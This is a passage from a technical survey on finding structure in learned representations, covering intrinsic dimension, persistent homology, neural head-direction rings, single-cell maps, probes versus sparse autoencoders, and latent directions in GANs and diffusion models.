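Geodesic distances also take a lot of computation, because each one requires a search. The computer starts with a straight line between two codes, decodes a series of points along it, and bends the line to reduce the squared gaps between successive outputs. Syrota and colleagues used eight decoders and picked among them at random along the path, which makes a route measure longer where the decoders disagree. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) describes newer methods that avoid much of this computation by using invertible models, in which the calculation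 is easy in latent space and the result carries over to the data.

### How many dimensions?

The intrinsic dimension of a data manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. It is the same in every smooth chart and for every reasonable way of measuring distance, just as a rubber sheet remains two-dimensional when stretching changes the distances on it.

Doimo explains an estimator that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If the points near each location are spread at random with constant density over d dimensions, then the probability that μ is larger than m is

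P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a curve, a quarter of those on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Given N points, the most likely dimension is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N)

Noise complicates estimates of dimension because a slightly blurred line looks two-dimensional from close up. Doimo generated 20,000 points along a spiral in the plane and added noise. The estimated dimension was 2 when the typical distance between neighbours was smaller than the noise, and 1 when that distance was more than ten times the noise. Doimo's version of the method compares more distant neighbours, such as the 4th and 8th, and looks for a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant.

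The method is much more accurate for low dimensions than for high ones. Given 32,000 evenly spread points, it estimated 1.97 dimensions for a two-dimensional cube but only 34 for a 50-dimensional one, where many points lie near the boundary. For 698 pictures of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, it estimated about 3.5 dimensions. The expected answer was 3, since the pictures vary in two directions of pose and one of lighting. An analyst without labels could have learned from this estimate that about three or four things vary, but not which things.

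Doimo also measured the intrinsic dimension inside networks. In the largest version of Image GPT, the image generator trained without category labels, the estimate rose, fell to about 24 halfway through the network, rose again to 28 and fell towards the output. The dip occurs where photographs with nearby representations tend to share a category. Doimo hypothesises that low dimension may accompany abstract content.

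### Peaks and clusters

The intrinsic dimension is also an ingredient in finding clusters. Doimo estimates the density of the data around a point as

ρ = k / (N V)

where V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that just reaches the point's kth nearest neighbour, with k = 30 in most of the work. Points where ρ is higher than anywhere nearby are density peaks. The method discards peaks that could be chance fluctuations and groups the remaining points around the others, without first flattening the data into two or three dimensions.

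Doimo applied it to 90,000 photographs from 300 categories in ResNet152, a network trained to classify photographs. At layer 34, the vectors formed a single peak. By layer 97 there were two, one for animals and one for objects, and peaks for individual categories appeared around layer 140. Near the output, how the peaks joined reflected how the categories are related.

The clustering used no labels, but ResNet152 was trained with them, so its representation was bound to reflect the labeled categories to some degree. In Image GPT, which was trained without labels, the density peaks did not match the categories. Clusters in such a network may therefore be real without matching the groups that people have named.

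Density also depends on the chart. If data points are spread evenly along the arc, their density is constant in t but proportional to w in w, so it is twice as high at w = 1 as at w = 0.5. Two equally good models can therefore have density peaks at different data points. Measuring volume with the pullback metric removes this disagreement, but again requires choosing how to measure distance in the data space.

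### Holes

The number of holes in a manifold, like its dimension, doesn't depend on the chart. The standard way to count them is persistent homology, the threshold test that Tandon and colleagues used on photographs of turning objects. A hole that lasts over a wide range of thresholds is probably real.

Mathematicians summarise the result in Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A circle has (1, 1, 0), a hollow sphere (1, 0, 1), and the surface of a doughnut (1, 2, 1), since it has two independent loops. A flat sheet and a solid ball both have (1, 0, 0), so persistent homology can't distinguish them. The method is also sensitive to outliers, because a few stray points can bridge a hole.

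### The head-direction ring

Neuroscientists have used these measurements to read a quantity from brain activity without first knowing its value. Some neurons in the mouse thalamus fire most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Theorists had predicted two decades earlier that the joint activity of such cells would form a ring. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) looked for it in existing recordings of mice searching for food, and set aside the measured head angles until the end. Their method works as follows:

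1. Estimate each neuron's firing rate from moment to moment. With 22 neurons, every moment becomes a point in a 22-dimensional space.
2. Use persistent homology to find the shape of the cloud of points. In one mouse, a single loop appeared at a threshold of about 16 and lasted until about 43, in units of the square root of the firing rate.
3. Estimate the intrinsic dimension, which was close to 1.
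4. Fit a closed curve through the cloud.
5. Choose an arbitrary starting point and direction, and label each position by its distance along the curve, scaled so that a full circuit is 360 degrees.
6. For any moment, find the nearest position on the curve and read off its label.

They compared these labels with the head angle only after assigning them. A camera had tracked the angle using lights on the animal. As with the shuffled photographs of the mug, they had to choose where to put zero and which way to count. With no further adjustment, the labels matched the angle very closely. In one mouse, the position on the ring accounted for 94% of the shared variation between neurons, compared with 75% for the measured angle. The ring probably tracked the animal's internal sense of direction, which can differ from where its head points.

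The method recovers distance along the ring, but it could not guarantee that equal distances stand for equal turns of the head. The theory had predicted that they would in these neurons, because a circuit that tracks direction by adding up turns should change by the same amount for each degree, and the prediction held. The same procedure could have stretched some angles and squeezed others for the turntable photographs, whose loops were far from round.

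The ring also appeared during REM sleep, when there is no head movement to compare it with. During non-REM sleep, a cone replaced the ring. Position around the cone still represented direction, while distance from the tip varied with the overall firing rate.

The recordings came from a region known to contain head-direction cells. Without that knowledge or the camera, the ring could have represented any circular quantity. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed rings for all seven mice, but limited their more detailed analyses to the three with a typical error below 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), a cut-off that requires the measured angles.

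They also usually compressed the data to a few dimensions before fitting the curve. *Quantifying the distribution of feature values over data* criticizes them for not testing whether the structure existed in the original space. As a check, however, they did fit the curve directly in that space. The fit was slightly more accurate for two of the three mice, although the procedure sometimes failed. Other work supports the ring. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* describes a one-dimensional structure with a single hole during both waking and REM sleep, and *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports decoding head direction from a ring in another brain area.

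### Two-dimensional maps of single cells

Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells. They often show the result as a map on which every cell is a dot and cell types appear as islands. The usual methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place cells with similar gene activity close together. According to *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data*, the standard procedure as of July 2026 is still to reduce the data by principal component analysis, link neighbouring cells, and use the links both to find clusters and to draw a UMAP map.

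In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that such maps do more harm than good when researchers use them to explore data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data. On average, fewer than 14 of the 30 matched. The maps also distorted distances, and some distortion is unavoidable because at most three points on a page can all be equally far from one another. One data set of mouse embryos contained more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight equidistant cells.

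These distortions can change conclusions. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two methods. Measured on the gene data, both methods mixed the cells about equally well, but on the UMAP maps one seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all. Changing how many neighbours the map-making method considers could also make a population appear or vanish. A match between the clusters and the islands on the map adds little evidence, because the standard software derives both from the same links between cells.

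Their best-known demonstration is a network called Picasso, which forces the cells into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and sometimes better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added four measures of neighbourhoods and clusters. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, compared with less than 62% on the elephant and on maps made by principal component analysis alone. The published cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured maps with well-separated clusters, so Lause and colleagues also simulated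 cells with known types and got the same result.

They also question whether the original distances are worth preserving. With thousands of noisy genes, distances in the full data separate the types less clearly than the maps do. This is a reasonable point, but a method that exaggerates the gaps between groups would also score well on separation. In March 2026, *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* still listed such exaggeration among the known faults of these maps, along with hiding variation in density and showing paths of development that do not exist.

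Both sides agree that t-SNE and UMAP maps distort distances and that nobody should base calculations on them. They disagree mainly about how to use the maps. Chari and Pachter would drop them from exploratory work, while Lause and colleagues would use them to form hypotheses and then check those against the full data. The elephant comparison does not show that the maps are arbitrary, because they clearly keep cell types together and the elephant does not. But the size of a cluster on a map, or the gap between two clusters, is poor evidence about the underlying data.

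A researcher who doesn't know the cell types in a data set can use only one of the six measures that Lause and colleagues compared. That measure is the share of a cell's nearest neighbours in the gene data that remain its neighbours on the map, and every map scored below 40% on it.

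## What do ground-truth labels add?

The shuffled photographs of the mug left 72 ways to assign angles, and two readings from the turntable's dial are enough to identify the correct one. Suppose a note records that the dial stood at 0 degrees for one photograph. This fixes the starting point and leaves two assignments, one for each direction round the loop. Suppose the note also gives 90 degrees for a second photograph, nine steps from the first in one direction and 27 in the other. Each step is 10 degrees, so the angles must increase along the shorter route. The other 34 angles follow from the order of the photographs and their even spacing. The second photograph can't be the one opposite the first, because it is 18 steps away in both directions and would read 180 degrees under both assignments.

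Two labels are enough to recover the mug's angles only because the analyst already has the loop and the person turned the mug by equal amounts. A linear probe would have 512 weights to set, and infinitely many settings would fit two examples perfectly. If the turns had been uneven, the two labels would still fix the start and the direction, but not the angles in between.

The readings also let us interpret the loop as the turntable's angle. Without them, it could have come from a lamp circling the mug. A third reading can test that interpretation, because if the loop had nothing to do with the turntable, the predicted angle would match the dial only about one time in 34. Labels can therefore remove a leftover symmetry, identify what a structure represents and test a claim. They can also help to choose among models that fit the unlabelled data equally well, though the mug example has only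 one network.

### Choosing a model with 100 labels

Some of the 12,600 models in the disentanglement experiment were good, but nobody could identify them without labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how few labels would solve this problem. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the analyst knows some of the true factor values. They tested 100 and 1,000 labelled examples on four collections of simple images, including dSprites. A hundred examples are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of the smallest collection.

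The researchers first trained 23,040 VAEs without labels and used the labels only to score the finished models. One score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the best coordinate carries about a factor than the second best. With only 100 labels, this score ranked the models in much the same order as most measures computed from 10,000 test examples. Another score was less reliable because it requires training a classifier for each coordinate, and in one collection the type of object has 183 possible values, more than the number of labelled pictures.

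The labels did not have to be precise. Locatello and colleagues tried rounding every factor to at most five values, replacing about a tenth of the values with random ones, and labelling only two factors. Rounding did not appear to harm the selection, random errors harmed it a little, and labelling only two factors harmed it somewhat more. They recommend labelling many factors roughly rather than a few exactly.

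Labels can also guide training. Locatello and colleagues trained another 28,800 models with a penalty for coordinates that failed to match the labelled factors. With 100 accurate labels, this worked better than using labels only to select a model in 70.5% of comparisons, but that fell to exactly half when only two factors were labelled. On photographs of toys, an encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than the methods that also used unlabelled pictures.

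Part of the gain came from an assumed order built into the labels, which places a medium square between a small one and a large one. Locatello and colleagues scrambled this order while still giving equal values equal labels. Before scrambling, training on 100 labels beat selection by the mutual information gap in 53.9% to 64.9% of comparisons, depending on the type of VAE. After scrambling, it did so in 30.5% to 39.5%.

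These results come from image collections with known factors. The simulated errors were random, but human annotators may make the same mistake repeatedly. The approach also needs inputs that people can interpret, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be used on activations from a language model.

### Pairs, dates and classes

Information weaker than a label can also rule out wrong axes. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) considers pairs of images for which somebody knows which attribute changed, but not by how much. In the example of discs that vary in size and brightness, two discs of equal brightness might be at (1, 1) and (0, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes their positions to (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which differ in both coordinates. Knowing that only the size changed therefore excludes the turned axes. It also identifies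 the coordinate that stands for size, though not which end of it means large. The paper reports that training a network to reconstruct such pairs may fail when the representation has too many coordinates, and that in general nothing guarantees the separation of every factor.

An auxiliary variable is something recorded alongside each input, such as a time or a class, that affects the factors without being one of them. Suppose we know only the day on which the program drew each disc. On Monday, size and brightness both have a variance of 1, so the cloud of points is round. On Tuesday, size has a variance of 4 and brightness still has a variance of 1. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the covariance of the two coordinates on Tuesday is

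(1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

so they are no longer independent, and the dates alone exclude the rotation. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would have stayed round and the dates would not have helped.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extends this idea to VAEs, whose decoders are curved. The factors must be independent of one another for each value of the auxiliary variable u:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × … × p(z_d | u)

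The factors' distributions must also change with u in sufficiently varied ways. Under these and some technical conditions, the factors are identifiable up to simple transformations. Earlier methods of this kind relied on more heuristic training tasks, while this one uses a version of the ordinary VAE objective. Dates and classes are often available without extra work, but we can't tell from them what a recovered coordinate means.

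### Choosing by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to choose a model with no labels at all. Since the VAE objective tends to favour one set of axes, as Rolínek and colleagues showed, runs that find those axes should agree with one another. Runs that fail should each mix the factors in a different way. The method works as follows:

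1. Train several models from different random seeds for each setting.
2. Compare each model with others that have the same setting, by measuring the similarity R between every coordinate of one and every coordinate of the other. Ignore the sign, which is arbitrary.
3. Leave out coordinates that a model doesn't use.
4. Score each remaining coordinate as (largest R)² / (sum of its R values). Average these scores over both models, and take the median over all the comparisons.

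If two models of the discs agree exactly, each coordinate has similarities of 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If one model's axes are at 45 degrees to the other's, all the similarities are about 0.71, and the score falls to about 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested this on six types of VAE. On average, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four measures that require labels, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. The four measures had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other. So agreement between runs predicted the label-based measures almost as well as they predicted each other.

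The method has several weaknesses, most of which Duan and colleagues list themselves. It cannot detect a single good model among bad ones, and it tends to favour models that have found only some of the factors. It assumes that each factor varies along a line, which excludes the angle of the mug. Agreement between models also shows only that the axes are repeatable, not that they are correct. Duan and colleagues reply that labels involve an arbitrary choice too. One can describe a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness or by its amounts of red, green and blue, and a label-based measure penalises a model that uses the other scheme. This objection is fair, but a user who needs a particular scheme still has to check which one the models found. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still described label-free selection as an open problem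 and proposed another method.

### Directions built from labelled concepts

With enough labels, a researcher can skip the search for good coordinates and look directly for a named concept. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, uses images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". It compares these pixels with the places where each unit of the network is most active, and names the unit after the best match.

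A concept activation vector can be the direction found by a linear probe, such as one trained to separate striped pictures from random ones, and it doesn't have to follow a single unit. A researcher can then move an activation slightly along this direction and see whether the network's score for "zebra" rises. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that such probes are arguably the most widely used supervised way to obtain these vectors.

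### Probes against sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels. Two large studies of language models in early 2025 compared such features with directions built from labels.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline was on a front page. They ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on each text and trained ordinary classifiers on the activation at the last token. They also trained classifiers that used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Both kinds of classifier needed labels, but the SAE features had been learned from unlabelled text.

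Kantamneni and colleagues then imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average result on test data, although the practitioner would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks. They had expected SAEs to help when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, because a classifier given a dictionary of ready-made concepts should have less to learn. They found no meaningful improvement on average, using between 2 and 1,024 training examples.

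The results depended a good deal on the strength of the ordinary classifiers. On 60 of the tasks, SAE classifiers that pooled information from every token beat ordinary classifiers that used only the last token 19.6% of the time, but this fell to only 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use every token.

Newer SAE designs improved at most slightly, by too little to distinguish from chance. In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* used the same 113 tasks to test a dictionary method that aims for consistent directions across random seeds. The method performed about as well as the strongest SAEs, so the extra consistency did not make the concepts noticeably easier to detect.

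In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, so each concept already had a matching feature. For each concept they generated 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model judged whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept, and they combined these ratings into one score from 0 to 2. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

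| Method | Use of labelled texts | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | Build the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Build the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | Choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |

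The two SAE rows show most clearly what labels add. Both use the same dictionary, but choosing the feature with labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often already contained a good feature, but its written description had not led to it. Wu and colleagues partly blame these descriptions, which often refer to single words and miss more abstract ideas. The detection task may have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

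Labels helped far less with steering. Using them to choose the SAE feature did not improve it, and the linear probe, which was excellent at detection, steered worse than either SAE feature. The labels recorded whether a text contained a concept, but not which change to an activation would make the model write about it.

The gap also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) analyses a network trained on data from a particle detector. A linear probe on all 256 coordinates could predict the error in a particle's estimated direction with a detection score of 0.925, but no individual SAE feature passed the validation tests for this property.

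### Replies on steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the poor steering results came partly from using the wrong features. A feature that responds to a word in the input does not necessarily make the model produce that word. One feature responded to "primary", but strengthening it a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly. To choose features without labelled texts, they strengthen each feature while the model processes a neutral phrase and check whether the words linked to that feature become more likely to come next.

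On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features that clearly passed this check raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 on one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 on the other. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs on these layers, and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Part of the improvement over their SAE scores was therefore there before any filtering. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the check, so they make SAEs look closer to LoRA than they are across all concepts.

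Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labels to name the features instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. When they kept the 50 best matches, steering was about as good as LoRA on several forums, though still worse than prompting. This is evidence only about the best-matched features. Surprisingly, the matches worked almost as well when the researchers did not filter features by their effects on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) is less encouraging about such statistical matching, because it found that the highest-scoring features were not the best set for steering across several methods and tasks.

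### What labels get wrong or leave out

A probe can be accurate without having found the property it was meant to find. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. A single SAE feature scored 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In this data set, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The ordinary classifier had the same flaw, and on other text it responded most strongly to punctuation.

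Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, create this problem on purpose. They start with a probe for people's professions that has also learned to rely on gender, and test whether removing a few SAE features corrects the probe. In ordinary research, people may not notice such a correlation. *Probing the Probes* points out that researchers often scrutinise directions found without labels, because they have to work out what these mean, but rarely question a supervised direction, which already has a name.

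Ground-truth labels can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. They relabeled 1,000 of the sentences using three language models, and the majority label contradicted the original for 25% of them. On those sentences, the SAE feature matched the majority label more often than a classifier trained on the faulty labels did. However, an ordinary classifier could also reveal the suspicious sentences, and the corrected labels come from language models, which may share some of the feature's mistakes.

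A missing label can be just as misleading. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of a post about PhD applications that briefly mentions Europe. Its author may not tag it "Europe", so a feature's correct response to the mention appears to be an error.

The most basic limitation of labels is that somebody has to think of a concept before labelling it. In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues use this to explain why SAEs lose the comparisons with probes and prompts. Detecting a known concept favours the original activation, because the SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about the concept. Steering towards a known concept favours prompting, because developers train language models to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt can produce a list of concepts that nobody has specified, such as the unexpected properties of headlines that attract readers. Peng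 and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of search. The comparisons on 113 tasks and 500 concepts cannot show whether they are right, because each test starts with a concept someone has already written down.

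## How are candidate directions found without labels?

A representation with hundreds of dimensions has infinitely many directions, and most of them mean nothing to a person. A researcher who starts without a concept has no examples to sort, so they need a rule for choosing which directions to examine. Every such rule assumes that meaningful directions share some property: the data vary a lot along them, moving along them changes the output a lot, their effects are easy to tell apart, or only a few of them are active at once.

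Researchers developed the first three rules mainly for image generators, where people can see what a direction does by moving along it and looking at the images. The fourth is the basis of sparse autoencoders, which have become a popular tool for language models.

### Directions with large variation

A GAN starts from a random vector z, usually drawn from a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. No direction in this space stands out, for the same reason that nobody could recover the axes for the discs. But StyleGAN, one of the leading GANs, first passes z through a small network that turns it into another vector, w, and the cloud of w vectors isn't round. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, assumed that the directions in which this cloud spreads most are the important ones. Their method has three steps:

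1. Draw many random vectors z and compute w for each.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which gives perpendicular directions (the components) in order of spread.
3. To edit an image, add a multiple of one component to its w and generate the image again.

In all the models GANSpace examined, only about the first 20 principal components made large changes to layout and viewpoint, while later ones changed appearance and background. Fixing the first eight coordinates for a picture of a cat and randomising the other 504 kept the cat's pose but changed its looks. Fixing eight random directions instead preserved almost nothing.

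A direction of large variation can still mix several properties. In a model of faces, the second component turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers of the generator gave a cleaner rotation. Other mixtures probably came from the training photographs, such as an edit that made a car sportier and also put it on an open road. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) found that GANSpace edits could be highly entangled, and that replacing principal component analysis with ICA improved them. This makes sense because ICA uses departures from a bell curve, which principal component analysis ignores. Härkönen and colleagues had observed such departures in the w vectors.

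### Directions with large effects

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without samples. Their method, SeFa, looks only at the generator's first step, which computes y = Az + b, where A is a table of learned weights. Moving z by α along a direction n changes y by αAn, whatever the starting image. If An is zero, the image doesn't change at all. They therefore looked for the directions of length one that make An as long as possible:

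n* = arg max ‖An‖² subject to nᵀn = 1

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. For example, suppose A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A step of length 1 along either coordinate axis changes y by √5, or about 2.24. A step along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 changes it by 3, and a step along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by 1. SeFa would return these two diagonals in that order. The calculation takes less than a second for a whole model. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is roughly principal component analysis applied to the weights, whereas GANSpace applies it to the vectors.

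SeFa failed to find a direction for eyeglasses in a model of faces. Shen and Zhou used a classifier for facial attributes to measure each direction's effect. A direction built from labels raised the score for glasses by 0.24, but also changed the gender score by 0.37. The closest SeFa direction raised the glasses score by only 0.09 and changed the gender score by 0.55. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large variation, so they don't meet SeFa's criterion. But people notice glasses immediately, so the size of a variation is a weak sign of its importance.

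When the map is nonlinear, the matrix of its derivatives, J, replaces A, and the directions with the largest effect are the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ. This product is the matrix G used earlier to measure distances along the data manifold. Because J varies from point to point, the directions are specific to each image.

In 2023, two groups applied this approach to the bottleneck of diffusion models, the deepest and most compressed layer of the network that removes the noise. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) first applied principal component analysis to bottleneck activations from many faces and found directions for pose, age, gender and smiling. They then computed how the network's output for a single face depends on the bottleneck. The leading directions made small local changes,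 such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, that they had not found by analyzing many faces.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, instead looked for changes to the noisy image that alter the bottleneck most. To reuse a direction on a second image, they mapped it into the bottleneck, projected it onto the directions available there for the second image, and mapped the result back. The leading directions depended on the text prompt. With the prompt "Lion", all of them followed the prompt.

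### Directions with distinguishable effects

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, started from the observation that a random direction usually changes several things at once, so that different random directions have overlapping effects. They reasoned that directions whose effects are easy to tell apart should each change fewer things. Their method trains a table of K directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, while the generator G stays fixed. Each training step works as follows:

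1. Draw a random code z, a direction number k and a step size ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate one image from z and another from z + εa_k, where a_k is the kth direction.
3. Show both images to the reconstructor, which guesses the direction number (k̂) and the step size (ε̂).
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions together to reduce the error.

The error is

L = L_cl(k, k̂) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|

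where L_cl is the usual penalty for assigning too little probability to the right category. The second term rules out a shortcut. Without it, a direction could turn every image into the same fixed picture, which would make k easy to guess. The directions must also have length one, because very long steps allow a similar trick.

Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning then looked at the images. They counted a direction as interpretable if it had the same effect on different images and changed a single, easily described property. The table gives the share of positive judgments and, in the last column, the reconstructor's accuracy at identifying the learned direction.

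| Images | Random directions | Coordinate axes | Learned directions | Reconstructor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Photographs of many categories | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The results on anime faces are the clearest evidence against the assumption. The reconstructor distinguished the directions almost perfectly, yet people could interpret only about a quarter of them. On celebrity faces the learned directions were no better than random ones, and on the photographs they were only slightly better than the coordinate axes. Still, the method found a direction nobody had specified, which turned the background of a photograph white without changing the object. Voynov and Babenko used it to produce training data for a network that separates objects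 from their backgrounds, and the network was competitive with others trained on similarly limited labels.

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, in *LatentCLR*, replaced the reconstructor with a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart. For each image they recorded how a step along direction k changed the activations at one layer of the generator:

f = G_layer(z + step) − G_layer(z)

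Training makes the changes from each direction similar across images and different from the changes made by other directions. This assumes that good directions have consistent, distinct effects. The directions can also depend on z, which allows the path to curve. One direction, learned only from images of bulbuls, a type of songbird, made the bird sit on a branch. Applied to a bulldog, it made the dog sit down or stand up.

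### Where the words come from

None of these methods names the directions it finds. Labels such as "smile" and "background removal" come from people who looked at the images. GANSpace came with sliders for exploring each component and a box for typing in its name, and SeFa had a similar interface. Voynov and Babenko relied on their eleven assessors. Park and colleagues write that a user who wants to turn straight hair into curly hair has to check by hand which direction does it, which is partly why they wanted to transfer directions between images.

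Since 2025, researchers have applied the same assumptions to newer generators. *SliderSpace* (2025) breaks down the variety of images that a diffusion model makes for a single text prompt, such as "toy", into many directions at once, which users control with sliders. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) extends SeFa's idea to the self-attention layers of diffusion models, which let different parts of an image influence one another, and again needs only the weights. *SCALEX* (2025) argues that methods based on contrastive learning, derivatives or principal components do not scale to large analyses because people must still inspect the results manually to interpret them. *ELROND* (2026) separates directions by applying either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to a diffusion model's gradients.

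### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis can return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, all perpendicular to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more concepts than that, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind this idea. An activation h is a weighted sum of directions,

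h = Dz

where the columns of D are the directions, each of length one, and z lists their strengths. There are many more directions than dimensions, the inner product of any two directions is close to zero, and only a few strengths in z differ from zero. These assumptions support one another. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space can grow exponentially with its dimension, but they interfere with one another slightly, so a network can read them reliably only if few are active at once.

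If the hypothesis is right, the analyst has to recover both D and z from a large collection of activations. An SAE tries to do this with two layers, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder measures how strongly the activation matches each feature, and σ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then adds up the remaining features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Training minimises

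‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, if present, penalises codes that are not sparse. The main designs differ in how they make z sparse:

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the strengths. The penalty also shrinks strengths that should be large. For a single feature of true strength a, minimising (a − z)² + αz gives z = a − α/2.
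- **TopK** keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- **BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some can use more features than others.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay as they are.

Reconstruction error does not train features that never activate, so Gerasimov and colleagues add a term that trains them to reconstruct what the active features miss.

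### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers but the network uses three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each activation contains one of three directions, with a random positive strength, and all three are equally common, so the points lie on three rays from the origin. Principal component analysis cannot identify these directions because the points, like the discs, have the same variance in every direction.

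An SAE can find the rays. Let the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder be the three directions, with no biases, and let σ be ReLU. For the activation 2d₁ = (2, 0), the encoder computes the inner products 2, −1 and −1. ReLU changes these to 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2d₁ exactly. The same happens on the other two rays. No other set of three directions can reproduce every point with one active feature, so sparsity alone determines the dictionary.

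Now let d₁ and d₂ be active together, each with strength 1. The activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its inner products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE picks the right features but gives each half its true strength, because the two directions partly cancel. A worse problem is that the three directions add up to zero, so d₁ + d₂ is the same point as −d₃. If strengths can be negative, the activation can be read either as d₁ and d₂ together or as d₃ with strength −1, and the second reading is sparser.

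### When is the dictionary unique?

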